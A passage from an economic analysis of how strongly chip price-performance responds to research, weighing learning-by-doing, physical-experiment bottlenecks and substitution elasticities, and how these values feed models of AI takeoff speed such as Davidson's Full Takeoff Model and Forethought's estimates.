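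They also say that learning across borders may include better equipment, such as lithography machines. Those machines come from research at companies like ASML, so research probably accounts for part of the 22.3 percent. Another study of memory chips, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found weaker learning after accounting for firms that make several products at once, and more learning early in a chip's life than later.

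### Why steady growth hides the cause

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law on 62 technologies, including memory chips, transistors and beer. They fitted several rules to the data up to a given year, then compared each rule's forecasts for the following years with what happened. Wright's law did best, but only slightly better than a general form of Moore's law in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output.

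A relationship that Sahal pointed out in 1979 explains the near tie. If cost falls at a steady rate and cumulative output grows at a steady rate, then cost also follows Wright's law, with b equal to the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative output. This is true whatever causes the cost to fall. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies, and that the measured values of b were close to Sahal's ratio.

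Dividing growth rates to estimate r has the same weakness. When price-performance, research and output all grow exponentially, research, output or time alone can account for all of the progress. Putting several causes into one equation doesn't solve the problem. Nagy and colleagues tried a rule that combined experience with time. It fitted past data well but gave such erratic forecasts that they left it out of their final comparison.

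Reverse causation makes experience look more important than it is, because cheaper products sell better. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that estimates of learning are therefore generally too high. Suppose that research alone makes computing 28 percent cheaper each year, as a continuous rate. Buyers respond to each 1 percent price cut by buying 1 percent more, and demand grows another 5 percent a year for other reasons. The amount of computing sold then grows 33 percent a year. Anyone who compared cost with cumulative output would get

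$$b = \frac{28}{33} \approx 0.85$$

and a learning rate of 44 percent, although experience contributed nothing. If buyers bought 1.8 percent more for each 1 percent price cut, as Irwin and Klenow assume for memory chips, the false learning rate would be 30 percent. That is close to the industry's old figure of 28 percent.

### Evidence from wartime factories

To separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time, economists need a period when output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed. Ford's output of one armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring. The labor needed to build each car kept falling, as Wright's law predicts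 when cumulative output is rising.

The drop in production matters because, without a large slowdown, experience would have been almost indistinguishable from the passage of time. Cumulative totals smooth out most changes in output. While Air Force production was building up, its monthly growth had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.6 points for growth in cumulative production.

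Lafond and colleagues jointly estimated the effects of experience and time in three datasets. The learning rates below follow from their estimates of b.

| Records | Learning rate | Share of the cost decline that time explains |
|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices for branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

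The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. A similar split between experience and research in chips would halve r.

But wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while the chip industry keeps replacing its designs and processes. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly research data for each product. Military research was growing fast, so some of its effect could have been counted as an effect of experience or time. They doubt this matters much, because military research often aimed at better weapons, not cheaper ones. Better and cheaper are harder to separate in chips, since a chip that does twice as much for the same price also costs half as much per operation.

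The chip industry has also had at least one political shock to output. Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the agreement affected two generations of memory chips about as much as a 25 percent rise in Japanese production costs. If research on those chips continued as before, the cut in output could help show how much production experience contributes, but Irwin and Klenow used it only to measure the agreement's effect.

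### The missing regression for chips

Ideally, a regression for chips would include both research spending and cumulative output, but nobody appears to have published one. Companies report their research spending as a total, and Siebert and Zulehner note that even patents are hard to assign to particular generations of memory chips. They instead infer each generation's development cost from firms' decisions, assuming that firms enter a new generation only if they expect to earn back the investment. The resulting estimate of research spending depends on a model of how firms behave, so it is a weak basis for testing what the research achieved.

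Studies of other industries have also had trouble separating research from other causes. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of a chemical company in which costs followed experience most closely for products with their own research projects, which suggests that the apparent effect of experience was partly due to research. In an energy study that included research spending, adding a time trend left the estimated effect of experience fairly stable but tended to absorb the effect of research.

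### Dividing the growth between research and output

Without such a regression, it is still possible to ask how much experience would have to matter for r to fall to 1. Suppose that price-performance depends on both cumulative research and cumulative output. Its growth rate is then

$$g_A = r\,g_R + b\,g_Z$$

where g_R is the growth rate of cumulative research and g_Z is the growth rate of cumulative output. Davidson's estimate of 5.2 sets b to zero. Take his growth rates of 28 percent for price-performance and 5.4 percent for research, and assume for illustration that cumulative output grew 15 percent a year. If b is 1, output accounts for 15 of the 28 percentage points and research for the other 13:

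$$r = \frac{28 - 15}{5.4} \approx 2.4$$

For r to fall to 1, research would have to account for only 5.4 points and output for 22.6, which requires b to be about 1.5 (22.6 ÷ 15). The table gives the equivalent learning rate.

| Learning rate | b | Points of growth from output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 20% (Irwin and Klenow's average) | 0.32 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 28% (the old industry figure) | 0.47 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
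| 36% (a high estimate for one memory chip) | 0.64 | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 15 | 2.4 |
| 65% | 1.5 | 22.6 | 1 |

The 36 percent figure, from earlier work by Flamm, is the highest estimate that Irwin and Klenow discuss. Even a b of 1 is therefore a generous allowance for experience, since it means that each doubling of output halves the cost. At the learning rates economists have measured, r falls from 5.2 to around 4, a smaller change than the choice of price index or research count can make.

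The margin is narrower if output is measured in operations instead of chips. In the earlier example, the amount of computing sold grew 33 percent a year. With that figure, a learning rate of 20 percent gives an r of 3.2, and a learning rate of 38 percent brings r down to 1. The memory-chip studies can't show which measure is right, because all chips of one generation store the same number of bits. But the number of operations sold rises partly because chips have improved, so counting operations attributes some of the results of research to experience.

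Progress could also come from outside both the industry's research and its production. If half of the growth in price-performance came from such sources (roughly the share that time explains in the wartime data) and the learning rate were 20 percent, research would account for 9.2 points and r would be 1.7. This combination is pessimistic, since the chip industry does much of the relevant research itself. But it shows that experience weakens the case for r above 1 more when other causes already account for a large share of the growth.

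### How far experience carries over to the next generation

Much production experience loses its value when a new generation of chips arrives, but the calculation assumes that experience accumulates for decades. Irwin and Klenow tested whether making one generation of memory chips lowered the cost of the next and found a substantial effect in only two of seven cases. Seven firms without experience of the previous generation entered the market for 64K chips, while five experienced firms left.

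Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that firms with experience of the latest manufacturing process were more likely to adopt the next one, but found no evidence that experience with older processes had the same effect. Goldberg and colleagues found somewhat more carryover in logic chips. They estimate that making a wafer of one type adds about a fifth as much experience with a second type as making a wafer of the second type does.

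If learning starts over with each generation, it can cut costs steeply without contributing much to the long-run trend. Suppose yields always rise from 10 percent to 90 percent. The cost per working chip then falls by a factor of nine during each generation, but the next generation starts at 10 percent again. Any gain between generations at the same stage therefore comes from whatever made the new generation better, not from learning.

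Learning can still add to the trend if companies make more chips in each generation. Each DRAM generation in Irwin and Klenow's data stored four times as many bits per chip as the last. Suppose a new chip costs as much as the old one did after the same number of units, and companies make twice as many in total. With a 20 percent learning rate, the final cost per bit falls fourfold from the new design and another 1.25-fold from the extra experience, or fivefold overall. Experience accounts for 14 percent of that progress, measured in doublings. If it accounted for the same share of Davidson's 28 percent, r would be 4.5.

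Most of the fourfold gain depends on work that companies do before volume production begins. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes how companies lose some of what they learned when they transfer a new process to the factory, because that knowledge applied only to the development site. Companies did better when they had dedicated development facilities, located them near the factory, and used the same equipment in both.

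### Production learning as engineering work

The same study found that the learning curve in chip factories comes from deliberate efforts to raise yields, not automatically from making more chips. Engineers have to find out why chips fail and change the process. IBM's engineers, for example, regularly compared the causes of defects in a memory chip at plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, and yields rose at both. When a factory introduces a new process, debugging it takes engineers away from improving the existing ones.

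AI could do much of this work. If AI did all of it, and yields depended only on how much engineering was done, production learning would become part of the self-accelerating loop. Suppose b is 1 and factory engineering effort grew at the same rate as output. Doubling both cumulative research and cumulative factory engineering would then produce 3.4 doublings of price-performance, 2.4 from research and 1 from engineering.

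That is an upper limit for this example, because engineers also need wafers to learn from, and although AI might analyze each defect in minutes, it can only examine chips the factory has made. Suppose automated research doubled price-performance in six months, while cumulative output still grew 15 percent a year. At b = 1, experience from those months would contribute only about a tenth of a doubling. Research would have to supply nearly all of the rest, so the value to compare with the threshold would be close to 2.4.

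## Evidence on physical experiments as a limit to automated chip research

Anyone who develops a new manufacturing process has to test it on silicon wafers, and extra thinking does not make a furnace or a stress test run faster. The threshold r > 1 assumes that AI can multiply every part of research. If it can multiply only the thinking, the threshold also depends on how much of chip research is physical and how well extra thinking can make up for a fixed number of experiments.

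### Which research needs silicon

Chip designers work almost entirely on computers. They choose an architecture, describe the circuits in code, simulate them to check that they behave correctly (verification), and lay them out on the chip. They first work with physical chips when the foundry sends back samples, which often have faults. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14 percent of chip projects needed no second version. Each new version has to be manufactured, which takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

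Manufacturing research needs tests on real silicon at every stage. For example, factories use plasma to carve transistors, and Lu writes in *Human–Machine Collaboration for Improving Semiconductor Process Development* that highly trained engineers still search by hand for machine settings that give an acceptable result on the wafer. Lu calls the rising cost of this work one of the bottlenecks in building chips. In a simulation by the toolmaker Lam Research, developing a single process step cost around $100,000. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps.

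Some physical work takes a fixed time. The industry's standard reliability test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The heat already speeds up aging, and more heat could cause failures that never happen in normal use. Other work needs expensive equipment. Imec, a Belgian research center, put the cost of a pilot line for its next generations of chips at €2.5 billion.

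### Adding a physical share to the threshold

The *Takeoff speeds report* splits research input into physical capital, K, and thinking, C:

$$I = K^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$$

The physical share, α, is the fraction of research spending that goes to equipment, materials and experiments. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, 1 percent more thinking adds 1 − α percent to research input, however scarce the equipment is.

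Suppose that AI does all the thinking on a fixed computing budget, so C is proportional to price-performance, A, while K stays the same. The idea production function then gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\beta}\left(A^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda} = A^{\lambda(1-\alpha)-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if λ(1 − α) is larger than β. Dividing by β turns this into

$$r(1-\alpha) > 1$$

Davidson's best guess for α is 0.3. At r = 5, this makes the product r(1 − α) equal to 3.5, well above the threshold of 1. Forethought assumes that thinking makes up 60 percent of chip research, which gives 3. It then doubles this to 6 to allow for more capable AI, and cuts it to about 4 because r will have fallen by the time AI takes over the research. At r = 5, α would have to reach 0.8 for physical experiments alone to stop the acceleration.

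Davidson's 0.3 comes from data on research in general, which put labor at 65 percent of costs, or as much as 90 percent if some ambiguous categories count as labor. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys companies' research spending. Its *R&D Performance and Funding Sources* reports that in 2021 labor made up 66 percent of research costs at chipmakers and 58 percent at makers of chip manufacturing tools. If all other costs are physical, α is 0.34 for chipmakers and 0.42 for toolmakers. The dollar amounts in NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* give an α of 0.35 for the two industries together and 0.37 for all manufacturing, so the general data were a fair guide to chip research.

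Cost shares can overstate or understate how much of the research is physical, though. Costs other than labor probably include design software and computing time, which AI could use as easily as people do. But some of the labor is physical. Technicians make up 11 percent of research staff at chipmakers and 43 percent at toolmakers. If all their work is hands-on and they earn as much as their colleagues, α rises to 0.42 for chipmakers and 0.67 for toolmakers. Technicians usually earn less, so these figures are probably too high.

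Chipmakers also bought $5.0 billion of buildings, equipment and software for research in 2021, which NCSES counts separately from the $47.4 billion they spent on research. Adding it would raise their α from 0.34 to 0.41, but could count some equipment twice if research costs already include its depreciation. The survey also leaves out work done outside the United States, which is a larger gap. TSMC and Samsung do most of their manufacturing research in Taiwan and South Korea, where the physical share is probably higher than at American companies that mainly design chips.

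The table shows how α changes the schedule of progress at r = 5. As in the earlier examples, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes two years.

| Physical share α | r(1 − α) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (thinking only) | 5 | 0.57 | 4.7 years |
| 0.3 (Davidson) | 3.5 | 0.71 | 6.8 years |
| 0.4 (Forethought) | 3 | 0.76 | 8.3 years |
| 0.67 (toolmakers, high estimate) | 1.7 | 0.91 | 23 years |
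| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | never |

The margin is much smaller if r is lower. Correcting Davidson's estimate in the same proportion as the estimate for chess software gave an r of 1.8. At that value, the break-even α is 0.44, only slightly above the toolmakers' 0.42.

The formula also allows progress to accelerate while people still do most of the thinking. If AI does a fraction f of the thinking and the number of human researchers stays the same, the condition becomes r(1 − α)f > 1. With r = 5 and α = 0.3, progress would accelerate once AI did 29 percent of the thinking, even if the laboratories never grew. This follows from the assumption that enough of one input can make up for a shortage of any other.

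### How well thinking can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If experiments become 1 percent more expensive relative to thinking, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ percent fewer experiments per unit of thinking. Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ is 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study the same problem for AI software, where the experiments need computing power instead of wafers. They use a more general formula that allows any value of σ:

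$$I = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight on experiments, which equals their share of research when K and C both start at 1. If σ is 0.5 and γ is 0.4, the formula simplifies to

$$I = \frac{1}{0.4/K + 0.6/C}$$

With K held at 1, ten times as much thinking raises research input 2.2-fold. Unlimited thinking reduces the second term to zero, so research input can rise at most 2.5-fold (1 ÷ 0.4). The next table gives this maximum for other values.

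| σ | Ceiling if experiments are 30% of research | Ceiling if experiments are 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.8 | 120-fold | 39-fold |
| 0.9 | 51,000-fold | 3,800-fold |
| 1 or more | none | none |

In the notation used here, Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth are:

- **σ above 1:** r > 1. The physical share drops out, because thinking can replace experiments altogether.
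- **σ equal to 1:** r(1 − α) > 1, which is Davidson's condition.
- **σ below 1:** β < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the technology improves.

Chips fail the last condition, since every estimate of their β is positive. So if σ is even slightly below 1 and the number of experiments stays fixed, automated chip research cannot keep accelerating forever, whatever the value of r.

Chips could still improve a great deal before progress slows to its old pace. If research input is 2.5 times its old level, the first doubling takes 40 percent of the time it used to. At r = 5, doublings return to their old length after about 6.6 doublings, when chips have improved nearly 100-fold. With σ at 0.8 and research input capped at 39 times its old level, progress stays faster than it was at the start for about 26 doublings. Forethought estimates that only 21 doublings remain before the Landauer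 limit, so a bottleneck of this kind might make little difference in practice, even though it would rule out a singularity in theory.

Nobody appears to have estimated σ for chip research. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for AI software with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies greatly increased the amount of computing they used per employee, which implies a σ of 2.58.

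But AI models also grew, so an experiment at the scale of the best models needed far more computing than before. When Whitfill and Wu measured experiments by how many runs of that size a company's computing could support, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The two results support opposite conclusions about an explosion. Both use 27 observations and assume that research computing was always a third of training computing.

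A study of chips would face the same choice of measure. Processing a test wafer costs more with each new generation, so a company's research budget could buy more hours of thinking per wafer without buying more full trials of its newest process. A result from an older process may not hold for the next one, so the number of full trials seems the better measure for manufacturing research, which is a reason to take a low σ seriously.

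Evidence from the wider economy supports the same conclusion. Jones and Tonetti model US growth when AI automates both production and research, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. In their model, growth accelerates, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks that improve least, which they call weak links, hold back the rest.

### How fast automation has to spread

The limit that physical experiments place on automated chip research stays fixed only if the same tasks continue to require physical work. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. A simplified version of their model, applied to chips, shows what that requires.

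Suppose again that σ is 0.5 and that 40 percent of research tasks are physical. Better simulators then take over some of these tasks, which now need only computing. How much this helps depends on whether the equipment those tasks used can do other physical tasks. A plasma tool freed from one experiment can run another, but a reliability oven cannot replace a tool that prints patterns on wafers.

| Tasks that are still physical | Ceiling if freed equipment stands idle | Ceiling if it moves to the remaining tasks |
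|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 20% | 5-fold | 10-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 40-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 160-fold |

Like Trammell's ceiling on parallel work, this ceiling has to rise by more than 15 percent with each doubling of price-performance for progress to keep accelerating at r = 5. The physical share of tasks must therefore shrink by more than 13 percent per doubling if freed equipment stands idle, or by more than 7 percent if it is moved. After ten doublings, the physical share would have to be below 10 percent in the first case and below 20 percent in the second. At r = 1.2, it must shrink by more than 44 percent per doubling in the first case and 25 percent in the second.

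If some tasks can never be automated, the share of unautomated tasks eventually stops shrinking and the ceiling stops rising. Each doubling then takes longer than the last. Chip research almost certainly has such tasks, because a company eventually has to make the new chip and test it. The size of the effect depends on the share of tasks that remain. If 5 percent remain and there is idle equipment, progress would stay above its starting speed for about 22 doublings, roughly as many as physics allows. If 20 percent remain, it would stay above that speed for only about 12.

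### What AI already does in chip research

Most uses of AI in the chip industry so far are in design. The best known is AlphaChip, a Google system that decides where to place large blocks, such as memory, on a chip. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those that took human engineers months. Google has since used it for several generations of its TPU chips.

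Other researchers dispute how well the system works. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested a version based on Google's public code and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, an optimization method from the 1980s, generally did better. Igor Markov, a chip design specialist, criticized the *Nature* paper for leaving out data and fair comparisons. Google's team replied that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on other chips, had used far less computing power, and had stopped training too early. *Nature* reviewed the paper and did not retract it, but added an addendum.

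Google's use of the layouts in real chips shows that they work, but not that they are better than what other software would have produced. Even a large advantage in placing blocks would be weak evidence about r(1 − α), because placement is a small part of designing a chip. No independent study seems to have measured what matters, which is how much sooner the finished chip arrives or how much better it is.

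Software vendors give figures for larger parts of the design process. Synopsys announced in 2023 that customers had used its AI tool on 100 commercial chips, and some reported threefold gains in productivity and up to 25 percent lower power use. The company chose which results to publish and did not report how the same teams would have done without the tool.

AI has also started to change the circuits themselves. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests computer programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Standard verification confirmed that the circuit still worked without them. NVIDIA has trained language models on its internal documents to answer engineers' questions, write scripts and summarize bug reports, all of which support verification.

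In manufacturing, chipmakers use machine learning to sort images of defects and to predict from sensor readings whether a process is drifting. They also need a great deal of computing to design lithography masks that compensate for the way light blurs the finest features. NVIDIA says its cuLitho software speeds up this calculation about 40-fold, and TSMC began using it in production in 2024. Most of that gain comes from running the calculation on GPUs, not from AI. The software is an example of chips helping to make better chips, but it does not shorten the time wafers spend in the factory.

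### Whether AI can get by with fewer experiments

Lam Research ran one of the few controlled comparisons of human engineers and algorithms in process development. Its researchers built a computer game that simulates plasma etching, in which players choose machine settings, pay for each simulated experiment and try to reach a target at the lowest cost. Semiconductor Engineering's *Virtual Process Game To Benchmark Performance of Humans And Computers* reports that human engineers did better in the early stages, while algorithms were far cheaper near the end, when the tolerances were tight. Having experts start and algorithms finish halved the cost of reaching the target compared with using only experts.

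The timing of the handover strongly affected the results. Slides from Lam Research show that the combination met the target in 42 percent of runs in one setup and 99 percent in another. The algorithms had trouble early on because they had few results to learn from. Future AI with an expert's knowledge of chemistry and plasma physics might not have that weakness.

The halved cost is a rough measure of how well thinking can substitute for experiments. If unlimited thinking lets a team reach the same result with half the experiments, it also lets the team get twice as much from the experiments it has. Taken at face value, Lam's result implies a ceiling of at least 2, which fits a σ of 0.5 but doesn't rule out a much higher σ. The algorithms were ordinary statistical methods from 2023, so better AI could probably save more.

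Better simulation could save even more experiments by replacing them. Designers already simulate a circuit extensively before paying for silicon, but many of the faults that survive are logic errors that more thorough checking could have caught, so extra thinking at this stage directly reduces the number of manufacturing runs. Manufacturing is harder to simulate. Gottscho notes in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development* that Lam's virtual etching environment is useful for comparing strategies even though its predictions are imprecise. Lu explains that data are too costly to collect for models to be accurate at the atomic scale. AI would therefore need many experiments to build simulators that could replace later ones.

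In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reportedly made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of nonstop work, though other chemists doubted that any of them were new. Advanced chip factories already move and process wafers automatically, so robots would save less time there. Robots would help toolmakers more, because 43 percent of their research staff are technicians. If robots did all of the technicians' work, the toolmakers' α would fall from the high estimate of 0.67 to 0.42, and r(1 − α) would rise from 1.7 to 2.9 at r = 5.

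Companies can also run more experiments. Wafers spend much of their time in a factory waiting for machines, so a company can speed up a test by giving it priority, which delays other wafers. Doubling test equipment would double the ceiling on research at any σ below 1. But a pilot line takes years to build and equip, so adding equipment is too slow to keep up with an AI workforce that doubles every few months.

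### How to measure substitution for chips

One option is to repeat Whitfill and Wu's analysis with data from chip companies. This would require each company's annual number of researchers and test wafers, and the cost of each. Companies publish their research budgets but rarely their use of test wafers. The results could also be misleading, because a company may run more wafers in a year when its research is going badly. An accident that shut a pilot line while the researchers kept working would give cleaner evidence. If progress nearly stopped, σ would be low.

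A more direct test would extend Lam's game to real silicon. The organizers would give many teams the same target for a process step but different amounts of AI thinking, then count the test wafers each team needed. The table shows the predicted number of wafers as a percentage of what a team needs today, assuming experiments make up 40 percent of research.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
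|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |

The bottom row applies Davidson's formula with Forethought's 60 percent share for thinking. It seems implausible that ten times as much thinking would let engineers develop a process with 3 percent of the wafers, which suggests that σ is below 1, at least for manufacturing. Whether σ is 0.5 or 0.8 matters more, because a value of 0.5 would limit progress after a few doublings, while with 0.8 physical limits might come first. If each attempt cost $100,000, as in Lam's simulation, a test with a hundred attempts would cost $10 million, or about 0.01 percent of the industry's annual research spending.

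## Values assumed in models of AI takeoff and economic growth

Any simulation of the arrival of advanced AI needs a value for how much faster chips improve when more research goes into them. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a short calculation by Forethought, and the economic model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) all start from the 5.2 that Davidson got by dividing growth rates, then adjust it in different ways to reach values between 1.8 and 5.2.

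### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 to estimate the length of AI takeoff, which he defines as the time between AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it. His best guess is that training the second takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. The model simulates, year by year, how better software, better chips and bigger budgets produce that increase.

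*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a model built around three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The hardware function combines human researchers, AI and physical equipment. At the start of the simulation, each doubling of cumulative research doubles FLOP per dollar 5.2 times.

In the simulation, unlike in the Cobb–Douglas formula, a shortage of equipment can limit the speed of research however much thinking AI adds. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, where he worked at the time, Davidson offers a "wild guess" that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. With a physical share of 0.3, that corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.8. At r = 5.2, progress under a 100-fold ceiling would stay above its starting speed for about 35 doublings, so physical limits would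 probably stop it before it slowed to that speed.

As chips approach those limits, r falls by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero at the limits. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the limits hardly affect the results if they are at or above 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar. A 2023 graphics card delivers about 5 × 10¹⁸, which leaves 21 doublings before that level, and r would stay above 1 for the first 17. Ho and colleagues' median limit for present chip technology is a 200-fold improvement, which would leave far less room.

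### Research spending before automation

People still do much of the research when takeoff begins, so the model also needs a growth rate for human effort. Davidson assumes that spending on chip research grows about 4 percent a year until AI can automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, then 17 percent a year as governments and investors take notice.

He based the 17 percent figure on earlier surges in research. US defense research grew 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew 36 percent a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. He would be surprised if chip research grew less than 8 percent or more than 35 percent a year.

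At r = 5.2, this would eventually raise growth in FLOP per dollar to 88 percent a year before counting any help from AI, but only after a lag of more than ten years. Spending is also capped at 3 percent of world output in the full report and 1 percent in the summary. If world output grows 3 percent a year, spending reaches the 1 percent cap after about 18 years, when FLOP per dollar would be growing 79 percent a year, still below 88. The model's takeoffs usually end long before that, and by then AI is doing most of the research.

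### How much r affects the length of takeoff

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different parameter values. For each parameter, half of the draws fall between a conservative value and a best guess, and half between the best guess and an aggressive value. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80 percent of takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

*GATE* gives the range for Davidson's r as 4.3 to 7.1, the lowest and highest of his historical values. If he also used that range in the simulations, none of the 10,000 runs started with r near 1. In that case, the results show how takeoff varies when returns to chip research are high, but not what happens when they are low.

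Davidson also varied one parameter at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value. The compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive work mattered most for the length of takeoff, and the returns to software research came fourth. The returns to hardware research were not among the seven most important parameters.

After investors take notice, spending on the largest training run grows 97 percent a year at first, software improves 31 percent a year, and FLOP per dollar grows about 28 percent a year. Adding these rates gives effective compute growth of roughly 156 percent a year, and chips contribute less than a fifth of that.

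| r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 38% | 166% |
| 5.2 | 28% | 156% |
| 4.3 | 23% | 151% |
| 1 | 5% | 133% |

Even at r = 1, effective compute grows only 15 percent more slowly than at r = 5.2. Once companies can no longer devote a rising share of the world's chips to one training run, spending growth falls to 22 percent and the difference increases to 28 percent. The calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which would widen the gap further. Still, a forecast of a short takeoff is weak evidence that the forecast depends on a high r.

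The value of r matters much more for the chips themselves. In the median results, the doubling time of FLOP per dollar falls from 3.1 years a decade before AI can automate all cognitive tasks to 1.2 years at two years before and 0.3 years at one year before. At r = 5.2, a doubling time of 0.3 years requires cumulative research to grow 44 percent a year. The same growth in research at r = 1 would double FLOP per dollar only every 1.6 years.

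### Forethought's adjustments

To estimate whether the chip technology loop would accelerate by itself, Forethought adjusted Davidson's figure to account for AI taking over the research. It lowered the figure from about 5 to 3 because only 60 percent of the research is thinking, raised it to 6 because more computing also trains more capable AI, and then lowered it to about 4 to account for falling returns.

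Only the last of these adjustments changes r itself. The other two account for how strongly a better chip raises research input. If s is the number of times a researcher's output per operation doubles when training compute doubles, the condition for acceleration is

$$r\,(1-\alpha)(1+s) > 1$$

With r = 5, α = 0.4 and s = 1, the left-hand side is 6.

The first adjustment is the one discussed in the previous section. The 60 percent figure is reasonable for chipmakers but may be too high for toolmakers, and more thinking may not keep making up for a fixed number of experiments.

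### Whether better chips count twice

The step that raises the figure from 3 to 6 has the largest effect. Suppose a company always uses half its compute to train AI and half to run it. If price-performance doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers and train the next model with twice as much compute. Forethought uses an estimate from Davidson that doubling training compute produces one to two doublings of output per operation. It takes the lower figure, so s = 1 and research input quadruples.

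This does not count the same chips twice, because each half of the company's computing has doubled. The uncertainty is in how much more research a better-trained model does with the same computing.

*GATE* cites evidence for a similar figure. Training a model with ten times as much compute improves its performance about as much as running the original model with 10 to 100 times as much, so each doubling of training compute is worth one to two doublings of running compute. But most techniques for trading training compute against running compute work only over a factor of 10 to 100, and even combinations of them rarely cover more than a few factors of ten. Forethought's calculation assumes the benefit continues for as long as chips improve.

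An example in Davidson's summary points to a lower s. OpenAI found that having a model write 100 solutions to a math problem and then choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A model 30 times as large costs about 30 times as much to run, so it does with 30 units of computing what the small model does with 100. Its output per operation is 3.3 times as high, a gain of 1.7 doublings. If it also took 30 times as much compute to train, or 4.9 doublings, then

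$$s = \frac{1.7}{4.9} \approx 0.35$$

Counting the work of checking the 100 solutions would raise this figure, while counting extra training data for the larger model would lower it. If s were 0.35, the 3 would become about 4 instead of 6.

One result on math problems is weak evidence about chip research. Some problems are too hard for a weak model however many attempts it makes, so a better-trained model is worth more on them than any number of copies of the weak one. If such problems are common in chip research, s could be well above 1. Making researchers more capable would also create fewer coordination problems than adding more of them. But engineers may already be good enough at choosing experiments that equipment limits them more than their ideas do. Forethought accepts that its loops would be weaker if extra intelligence did not help much with research.

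The table applies Forethought's 60 percent share and its final cut of one-third to different starting values. The starting r of 2.6 is Davidson's 5.2 cut in half, assuming that half of the 5.2 came from transistor shrinking and that shrinking ends. The starting r of 1.8 comes from correcting 5.2 in the same proportion as the estimate for chess software was corrected.

| Starting r | No gain from better training (s = 0) | s = 0.35 | s = 1 (Forethought) | s = 2 |
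|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

If Davidson's value of 5.2 is right, the loop accelerates even without the doubling, but if the true value is closer to 2, whether it accelerates depends on the doubling.

### Falling returns and the 65 percent

Forethought suggests the cut from 6 to 4 without a calculation. Under the Full Takeoff Model's rule, r loses a third of its value when chips have used up a third of the doublings available to them. How soon that happens depends on the limit:

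- With 7.6 doublings left, the median for present chip technology, r loses a third after 2.5 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 1.7 years, that takes about four years.
- With 21 doublings left, the distance to the Landauer limit, it takes seven doublings, or about 12 years.

The cut is therefore about right if AI takes over chip research within a decade or so and a new technology replaces silicon transistors in time. It is too small if AI takes over late in the life of silicon transistors. Forethought reduces its estimate further, by an unspecified amount, because some experts think silicon transistors are close to their limits. It still expects the result to be comfortably above 1.

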